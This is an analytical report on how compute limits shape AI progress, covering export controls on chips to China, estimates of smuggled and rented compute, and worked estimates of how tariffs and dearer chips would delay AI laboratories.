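A slowdown delays only the progress that remains when it begins, and progress in 2026 has moved some milestones ahead of OpenAI's projected slowdown. An AI system that can handle 40-hour tasks in November 2026 needs about two more doublings to handle tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours. That would take until mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and until early 2028 if each takes seven. Both dates are earlier than the slowdown forecast of 2033 and the old trend's 2029, and by then compute growth on OpenAI's projected path would barely have begun to slow.

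METR's horizons describe tasks whose results a computer can check. The November update also included work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. He extrapolates from the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index that their time horizon at 80% reliability was 26.7 hours on 1 September. OpenAI's internal estimate for real work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

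On that measure, almost all the growth needed to reach month-long tasks is still to come, and a slowdown would delay most of it. If the 12-minute horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month in 2032. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028 and the proportional rule held, it would reach that length in 2036, more than four years later. Both dates would be even later if real-work horizons keep growing as slowly as Naam found.

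## What have export controls shown?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on how AI research responds to losing compute, because they apply to laboratories in some countries and not in others. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 14% of the world's AI compute, yet their best models had trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023.

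Chinese laboratories could read American papers, train on the output of American models and get many of the chips that American officials wanted to keep from them. Their progress therefore doesn't by itself show that research needs much less compute than budgets suggest.

### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips exporters need a licence to sell abroad. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria identified which chips each rule change stopped and which ones Chinese buyers could still get.

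| Date | Change | Best Nvidia chips still legal to sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, and on chipmaking equipment | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Much stricter limit on arithmetic speed | H20 |
| December 2024 | Tighter limits on chipmaking tools | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | None of comparable speed |
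| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction, after which China restricted H20 imports itself | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | H200, with a licence |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. They had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links between chips. The H20, which replaced them, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200.

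In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it was the first rule to control exports of the weights (parameters) of the most advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence to export the H200 or its equivalents to China. An exporter must show that its sales will not make American customers wait longer for their own chips, and its shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000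 H200s have reached mainland China since the government allowed the sales in December 2025.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the end of that exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above that level have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

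### How much compute China lost

Zakaria counted chips from every source and converted them into H100-equivalents, using the number of 8-bit operations each chip performs per second.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
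| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, so other countries had about six times as much compute as China. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino reported in ChinaTalk that he also arrived at 2.8 million when he estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need. He relied on a lot of guesswork and accepts that both estimates could be wrong by the same amount.

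Chips obtained through official channels account for much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which make up about half of Zakaria's total.

The estimate for smuggling is one of the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started with the almost 300,000 chips reported missing from legitimate sales in indictments and news reports, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one probably handles, which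 gave 700,000. Nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's range is 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics support the view that smuggling is large. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimated that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is enough power for about a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. This is above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and it includes chips that arrived in 2026.

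Even when Chinese buyers imported chips legally, they got less compute for their money. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which together had the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s. In the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, an H100 cost about $25,000 before the smuggler's markup, so the same money would have bought about 720,000 of them. For these buyers, the October 2023 rule had much the same effect as more than tripling the price of arithmetic. But the H20 has fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than the H100 for serving users, so the loss was greater for training than for inference.

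Smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a laboratory with a fixed budget gets a third to a half less compute from them. The total loss is at least this large, because Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought the best chips freely.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap left by export controls. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance. Huawei's total compute would then be about 4% of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the main limit on Huawei's production is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

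Large training runs also need many chips in one place. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That would be one of the largest totals in China but only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

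Rented chips were probably useful for research, although Zakaria thinks that delays in sending data over long distances probably keep Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training. Those delays would matter if a laboratory split one training run between China and another country, but a run inside a single overseas data centre doesn't need a fast link to China. The November 2026 rule threatens the largest source of compute in Zakaria's count.

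The rule has already had some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) forecasts that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would widen the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027 from six times to twelve times. By 2030 the gap would be between five and seventeen times, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

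### The gap between laboratories

National totals include compute for serving customers and for companies that do no AI research, so the closest measure of research compute is what individual laboratories spend on it. According to figures that Denain and Wu compared, OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are small next to Alibaba and ByteDance, whose research compute is not public, so these ratios probably exaggerate the gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

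The compute gap between US and Chinese AI labs has probably widened. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. China's share of that total fell over the same period.

Training runs give another comparison. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

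| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8×10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9×10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 |
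| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5×10^25 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 145.1 |

Epoch AI calls the compute figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and most of the scores are uncertain by about three points either way. Even so, the differences in compute are very large. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max probably used less training compute than GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier, but scored almost 20 points higher.

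DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about one ninetieth of the training compute, even though xAI, which makes Grok 3, could buy any chip it wanted. The comparison favours DeepSeek because R1 works through problems step by step before answering, which raises scores, while the version of Grok 3 in the table answers without doing so. Even so, training compute alone doesn't determine a model's score.

### The gap in capability

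Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Over that period, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 months, on data up to December 2025. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's AI Index. This gap sounds smaller, but a percentage gap in scores is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the test and does not show how long it would take to close.

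The closest measure for 2026 compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January.

The gap in points has hardly changed, even though the lag is now four months rather than seven. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.7 points more than Qwen3-Max. If the leading models now gain points faster, the same gap in points amounts to fewer months, so the lag could shrink without Chinese laboratories getting any closer in capability.

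News reports in late November predicted that the gap would grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

### Working with weaker chips

DeepSeek is the best-known case of research under scarcity. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the company used H800s for V3, the language model it released in December 2024, and for R1, which it built on V3. In its technical report, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That total excludes earlier research and experiments.

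Four of DeepSeek's methods did most to save compute, memory or communication:

- **Mixture of experts.** V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or part of a word.
- **Compressed attention.** To relate each word to earlier ones, a model stores data about the whole text so far. DeepSeek compressed that data, which saves memory when the model runs.
- **Lower precision.** Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory and less time to process.
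- **Scheduled communication.** Engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit.

The last method was a response to the H800's slow links, while the others would help a laboratory with any chip. V3 is therefore good evidence that engineers can work around slow connections, but weak evidence about the effects of a shortage of computing power, because the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100. DeepSeek was also still using H800s more than a year after BIS stopped Nvidia from selling them.

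Tencent worked with a more severe limit, powering its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examine the model in *Whack-a-Chip* and argue that efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls first gave the United States. One model cannot show how much further Tencent would have got with better chips.

Chinese developers describe compute as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, says the model has less world knowledge than the best closed models because DeepSeek trained it with less compute, and that the company planned to use more. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba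 used most of its compute to meet customer demand. According to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions when its servers were nearly full.

Lin complains that a compute shortage cuts research most, because companies serve customers first. If so, China has fallen further behind in research compute than in total compute. But Chinese executives have a reason to blame a chip shortage, since doing so excuses weaker models and strengthens their case for government support.

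### Studies of the controls' effect

Econometric evidence on the controls concerns chip companies, not AI laboratories. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company that has lost its foreign suppliers has good reason to spend more on research even if it gets less for the money, and patent counts are a rough guide to quality. Chip companies may also gain when the controls remove their foreign competitors, whereas AI laboratories only lose a supplier.

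A similar study of AI laboratories would compare the progress of Chinese developers before and after a rule with that of developers elsewhere. The October 2022 rule is poorly suited to this because OpenAI released ChatGPT weeks later, and the response to it changed every laboratory's plans and budget. The licence requirement for the H20 began more abruptly, but it lasted about three months, and the chip was mainly useful for inference. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those months.

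Researchers also lack data on how much compute each Chinese laboratory has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing capacity and suggests that the controls may have given Chinese owners a reason to be more secretive.

### Low sensitivity or easy copying?

Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from their compute. By the delay formula for a one-off cut, a laboratory with a sixth of its rival's compute should be at most 18 months behind if compute grows 3.3-fold a year. The actual gap is less than half that. One could take this as evidence that research is not very sensitive to compute.

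The training runs are hard to reconcile with that explanation. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 5 points more. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, 5 points corresponds to only about 2.1 times as much effective compute, so Moonshot AI's algorithms would have to be about seven times as efficient as OpenAI's. Kimi came out three months later, which explains a factor of about 1.3 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Low sensitivity to compute could explain how a laboratory that runs fewer experiments keeps up with OpenAI, but not how its algorithms become several times as efficient as OpenAI's.

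Some of this apparent lead may be an error, because Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-5 could be too high or the slope of the index could be wrong for these models. Laboratories with little compute may also have steered their research towards methods that suit small training runs. But learning from competitors, which laboratories can do in several ways, would produce the same pattern.

Developers can save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. A Chinese model distilled from American systems benefits from the compute used to build them, but the developer's own total doesn't include it. DistilBERT is small and old, so the saving for a modern model could be quite different.

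Ideas also spread without distillation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research showing that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 did their undergraduate degrees in China, and argues that frequent job changes spread knowledge between companies and countries. Laboratories also learn from their rivals' successes. Once OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could produce models that reason step by step, other laboratories knew the approach was worth their compute and could skip many failed experiments.

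Chinese companies could legally buy chips with full arithmetic speed until October 2023, and their 2024 models still relied on those chips. After October 2023, they rented and smuggled a large share of what they needed. Models from 2023 and 2024 therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a severe shortage.

If the controls had barely slowed research at Chinese laboratories, those laboratories should sometimes have taken the lead, but none has done so on Epoch AI's index since 2023. This pattern fits copying better than it fits the view that research speed depends little on compute. The evidence is not conclusive, because a laboratory with much less training compute could stay behind even if its algorithms were just as good.

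The next year might have provided a better test, but *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes Washington and the American laboratories moving against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in a single month. Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months before these changes and expects it to grow to nine. Doubling the compute gap, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, would add at most seven months to the lead if Chinese compute then grew 3.3-fold a year. Loss of compute alone could therefore explain the forecast, but loss of access to American models could also account for it. Separating the two effects would require a change that affected chips but not distillation, or the reverse.

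### A laboratory with nobody to copy

A laboratory at the frontier has far fewer outside ideas to copy than a follower does. Suppose a follower does no useful research of its own and adopts the leader's methods seven months after the leader finds them. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the leader's algorithms are always 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's, whether the output elasticity of compute is 0.2 or 0.7. Real Chinese laboratories do original research, as DeepSeek's methods show, so their gap with the United States depends partly on their own compute. But the more they copy, the less useful the size of that gap is for estimating the elasticity.

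Losing five sixths of its compute would probably hurt OpenAI or Anthropic much more. With an output elasticity of 0.67 and σ of 1, either company would keep only about 30% of its research effort, and it would have no stronger model to distil. The maximum delay of 18 months would still apply if it kept its staff and its compute growth recovered. The seven-month figure is better evidence of how quickly a follower can catch up than of how long a leader would be delayed.

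Under the export controls, American laboratories kept their compute and went on producing ideas that Chinese developers could copy. A tariff or recession that hit every laboratory at once would also slow the leading ones, which would slow other developers further by leaving them less to copy.

The same applies to replacing lost chips. Chinese companies found substitutes because the rest of the world had plenty of Nvidia chips, and someone in Malaysia or Singapore was willing to rent out or resell them. In a worldwide shortage, every laboratory would compete for the same chips, and there would be no better-supplied market to buy from.

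DeepSeek's engineering is easier to transfer because the company published its methods, so American laboratories can use them on better chips. Frontier laboratories have probably adopted the useful methods already, so one that lost compute today could not count on gaining much from them.

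## What would tariffs and dearer chips do?

Export controls deny chips to buyers in particular countries, while a tariff makes chips more expensive in the country that imposes it. A tariff slows research only if sellers pass the cost on, laboratories respond by getting less compute, and some of that reduction is in research compute. If a 25% tariff covered all the computing equipment in a data centre, a laboratory with a fixed budget would fall about six weeks behind. American tariffs in late 2026 exclude most of that equipment, so their effect has been much smaller.

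### American tariffs in late 2026

American law gives the government two main ways to impose these tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) respond to unfair foreign practices.

| Duty | Rate | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain advanced chips (Section 232), since January 2026 | 25% | Large US data centres, US research, startups |
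| Steel, aluminium, copper and lumber (Section 232) | 50% on most steel, aluminium and semi-finished copper, as set in 2025 | Vary by product and country |
| Most goods from 60 economies (Section 301), since July 2026 | 10% or 12.5% | Semiconductors, goods under Section 232 tariffs |
| Chinese semiconductors (Section 301), since January 2025 | 50% | Vary by product |
| Goods from 14 economies (Section 301), proposed in November 2026 | Up to 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the EU and Switzerland; up to 40% for China | Semiconductors, IT equipment, metals |

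The chip duty covers only products whose chips fall into one of two narrow bands of arithmetic speed and memory speed, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's H100 falls outside the bands because its memory is too slow, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do because they are too fast.

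Even a covered chip is exempt if it goes to an American data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) concludes that the duty is aimed mainly at chips for computing outside the United States, such as the H200s that the government allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The duty had almost no effect on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes this to the data centre exemption, but the duty's narrow bands would have excluded the newest chips anyway.

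The exemption may not last. The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report on data centre chips by 1 July so that the president could reconsider the duty. It also outlined a second phase with broader tariffs. The report was still unpublished at the end of August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that companies producing in the United States would not pay the broader tariff (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). A separate exemption covers research and development in the United States, defined broadly enough that it might include a laboratory's experiments, but a laboratory that moves chips between research and serving customers every week would struggle to certify which ones qualify.

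The Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and a temporary 10% tariff replaced them until July. According to Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026), USTR then imposed the Section 301 duties on 60 economies that the agency says do too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Importers sued the same day. The duties exclude everything already subject to Section 232 tariffs and, according to the research firm TrendForce, semiconductors. Servers from Mexico are also exempt if they qualify under the North American trade agreement.

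The tariffs proposed in November on countries with excess manufacturing capacity would take effect only after a public hearing in January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap for Korea* (2026). The proposals leave out semiconductors and IT equipment, whatever their use, according to 안 (2026) in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, published in South Korea's Electronic Times. JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* reports that a further duty on Chinese chips is set at zero until June 2027.

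For now, tariffs raise the cost of an American data centre mainly through its building materials. Steel, aluminium, copper and lumber have their own Section 232 duties, according to the White House fact sheet. If imported metal made up 5% of a data centre's cost and faced a 50% tariff, the total cost would rise by 2.5%, enough to delay a laboratory with a fixed budget by about a week.

### Who pays when chips are sold out

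The importer pays the tariff to customs but may recover some of it by paying the seller less. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tariff is S/(S+D), where S is the price elasticity of supply (the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1%) and D is the size of the price elasticity of demand. If D is 1, buyers bear three quarters of the tariff when S is 3, half when S is 1, and none when S is 0.

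Over a few months, the supply of AI chips hardly responds to price. Chipmakers attach high-bandwidth memory to each processor through advanced packaging, which only a few factories can do at scale. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to double its packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not meet demand. Three companies make nearly all the memory, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Data centres also have to wait for grid connections and gas turbines. Over several years, companies can expand packaging, memory and power capacity, so supply responds more to price (S rises) and buyers bear more of a lasting tariff.

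The formula assumes that the price rises until demand equals supply, but Nvidia has often sold out at prices below what some buyers would have paid. Suppose a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and buyers who miss out would pay up to $40,000. After a 25% tariff, the buyer pays $37,500 and Nvidia still sells every chip for $30,000. If buyers would pay only $35,000, Nvidia has to cut its price to $28,000 and still makes $20,000 on each chip. Nvidia sells the same number of chips in both cases, but a laboratory with a fixed budget gets fewer of them and other buyers take the rest.

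Nvidia's large margin lets it absorb a tariff, but it has no reason to do so while other customers are waiting. If the United States is the only country to impose the tariff, Nvidia can sell the same chip abroad for $30,000, so an American buyer has to match that price and pay the duty as well. However, American companies buy most of the world's AI chips, and buyers elsewhere could not take them all at the old price, so Nvidia would probably have to bear part of a tariff on every American purchase.

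### Building data centres elsewhere

An American company's chips don't have to be near its laboratory, so it can rent a data centre in Canada or Norway without paying the American tariff. This limits how much a tariff can raise its costs. If building abroad costs 8% more and a tariff would add 15%, the company can put its next data centre there and get 7% less compute for its money, instead of 13% less. The world's supply of compute might not shrink.

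Moving data centres abroad takes time and can be difficult. A foreign site needs power, shipping advanced chips to some countries requires an American licence, and a company may not want to keep the weights of its best model abroad. Companies also can't easily move a half-built data centre. A sudden tariff would therefore cost them more in its first year than in its fourth, if foreign sites had power to spare.

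The main estimate of the effect on American construction is in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. The paper calculates that a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers would put about $900 billion of planned American investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. CCIA's members would pay much of the tariff, so it has an interest in a high figure. An earlier version of the analysis counted projects that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere, but only cancellations and delays reduce the compute available to a laboratory that can use foreign data centres.

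### A 25% tariff, step by step

Suppose computing equipment makes up 60% of the cost of a data centre, the government puts a 25% tariff on all of it, and sellers pass the whole tariff on to buyers. Suppose also that a laboratory has a fixed dollar budget for compute, can't build abroad, and normally increases its compute 3.3-fold a year.

1. The tariff raises the cost of the data centre by 0.25 × 0.60 = 15%.
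2. The same budget buys 1/1.15 = 87% as much compute, a cut of 13%.
3. At 3.3-fold growth, the laboratory makes up the difference in ln 1.15/ln 3.3 = 0.117 years, or about six weeks. By the usual formula for a one-off cut, this is the longest delay to its progress if it keeps its researchers.

It is realistic to assume that equipment makes up 60% of the cost of a data centre. CCIA estimates that the same tariff amounts to an effective tax of 15.6% on data centre construction, which implies an equipment share of 62%. With an output elasticity of 0.67, the reduction in compute lowers research effort by about 9%.

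The full 13% loss builds up gradually because a tariff applies only to new equipment. A laboratory whose compute grows 3.3-fold in a year buys 70% of its year-end stock during that year. If it retires nothing, its total compute is 9% lower after one year than without the tariff, and 12% lower after two. A laboratory that rents all its compute could be affected sooner, because owners of older chips can raise their rents when new chips cost more.

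### How strongly demand responds to price

The example assumes a price elasticity of demand of −1, because the compute budget is fixed. A laboratory that has a fixed budget for compute and staff together can move money between them. If s is compute's share of that budget and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, the size of the price elasticity is

D = σ(1−s) + s

With s at two thirds, D is 0.67 if σ is 0, 0.90 if σ is 0.71, 1 if σ is 1, and 1.53 if σ is 2.58. A 15% rise in the price of compute then cuts purchases by 9% if σ is 0 and by 19% if σ is 2.58. When researchers can easily replace compute, a tariff reduces the laboratory's purchases more, but each lost chip slows its research less.

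Budgets aren't fixed over longer periods, because investors and customers spend more on AI when it gives them more for their money. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that cheaper AI raises total spending on compute. DeepSeek had just released R1, and some commentators expected more efficient training to reduce demand for chips.

Epoch AI argues that better algorithms have two effects. They make large training runs more rewarding, which encourages laboratories to build bigger ones. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers use AI for work they would otherwise have given to people or other tools. The second effect raises total spending on AI only if AI is a gross substitute for other goods, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them exceeds 1. If AI is a small part of the economy, halving its price raises spending on it by about 41% when the elasticity is 1.5 and lowers it by about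 29% when the elasticity is 0.5.

Computers have been on both sides of that threshold. Their share of American GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 as computing got cheaper. The share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests this was because consumers had bought most of the computers they wanted, and expects AI to avoid this limit if it can replace human labour widely. American wages and benefits come to about 60% of GDP, roughly 100 times what the country was spending on all computing hardware.

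Epoch AI supports its argument by noting that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. This shows only that better algorithms did not stop spending from growing. Investors might have spent more for other reasons, such as the success of ChatGPT. Such trends can also give misleading estimates of elasticity. Using OpenAI's figures, if each dollar bought 40% more compute every year while spending grew 3.7-fold, dividing the growth in compute by the fall in its price would give an elasticity of almost 5. A 10% tariff would then cut OpenAI's compute by over a third, which is implausible.

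In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Mert Demirer and colleagues estimated that customers' short-run price elasticity of demand for language models was just above 1 in size, so a price change barely affects total spending. The response is probably larger over several years, since companies have to reorganise their work before they can use much more AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues make this point about substitution between AI and labour in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), but their results are preliminary, and they warn that a few frontier companies dominate the data.

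If cheaper AI does raise spending, dearer AI should lower it, and the fixed-budget example understates the long-run effect of a tariff. A tariff raises the price of compute without making algorithms any worse, so only the second part of Epoch AI's argument applies in reverse. For a 15% rise in the cost of compute:

| Size of the price elasticity | Fall in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
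| 0.5 | 7% | 3 weeks |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 13% | 6 weeks |
| 1.5 | 19% | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 24% | 12 weeks |

### What laboratories did when prices rose

Chip prices rose in 2026 without any tariff, which gives some evidence about the first rows of the table. Memory became scarce because AI servers need a lot of it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest memory makers, to secure supplies for its data centres. Two months later Micron, the third largest, said it would leave the consumer memory business to serve larger customers. AI companies reserved memory in advance, and people buying phones and personal computers bore much of the shortage.

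Rental prices for chips had been falling until then. An H100 that rented for up to $8 an hour in 2023 cost about $2 in late 2024, as supply caught up with orders. An ageing chip normally gets cheaper every year, so a rise in its price is a clear sign of scarcity. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving blocks of H200s by about 15%, the same increase as in the worked example. In the third quarter, Anthropic accepted an operating loss to get expensive short-term compute.

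These cases suggest that the leading laboratories' short-run demand is much less elastic than −1. But their budgets were rising fast enough to hide the effect of a price increase, and the laboratories expected the extra compute to earn revenue. A laboratory that could not raise more money would have had to cut its purchases.

The average price of imported servers can rise while the price of compute falls, because a server full of AI chips does far more arithmetic than the ordinary server it replaces. According to CCIA, the number of digital processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA takes this as proof that servers have become more expensive, but the price of compute could still have fallen.

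### Customers or research

If a laboratory splits its compute evenly between customers and research and takes the whole 13% cut from research, it loses 26% of its research compute, and the delay is about 13 weeks instead of six. If it takes the whole cut from customers, they have to use 26% less compute.

A laboratory could keep its research at full size by charging customers more, so that they use less compute. If customers' price elasticity is −1, raising prices by 35% would cut their use by 26% and leave revenue unchanged. If the elasticity is −2, a 16% rise would cut use by the same amount, but revenue would fall by 14%, leaving less money for research. A laboratory that raised its prices alone would lose customers to its rivals, but a tariff raises costs for every American laboratory at once, which makes it easier for them all to charge more.

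Laboratories with long-term customer contracts have less freedom, at least until those contracts end. Alibaba's researchers have complained that serving customers takes most of their compute, and a tariff would probably cut research by more than 13% at a laboratory in that position.

### If the tariff also slows construction

A higher price cuts compute once, but construction delays can cut it much further. Companies may postpone a data centre until they know the tariff rate, or redesign it around American-made parts to qualify for a lower one. Stan points out that operators planning American data centres in August 2026 had to assume that the exemption would survive. Uncertainty can also speed up purchases, because a company that expects a tariff next year has a reason to import its servers now.

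The table below starts from the six-week delay in the worked example and assumes that capability follows compute exactly.

| Effect on construction | Total delay |
|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks |
| All growth stops for three months, then resumes at its old rate | 19 weeks |
| Compute grows 3-fold instead of 3.3-fold a year for two years | 14 weeks |
| Compute grows 2.7-fold a year for two years | 24 weeks |
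| Compute grows 3-fold a year for good, for a milestone otherwise four years away | 25 weeks |

Two years of growth at 3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold delay progress more than the tariff's direct cost does. A short tariff with a known end date might therefore do less harm than a long debate over whether to impose one.

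## What would a recession or a fall in AI investment do?

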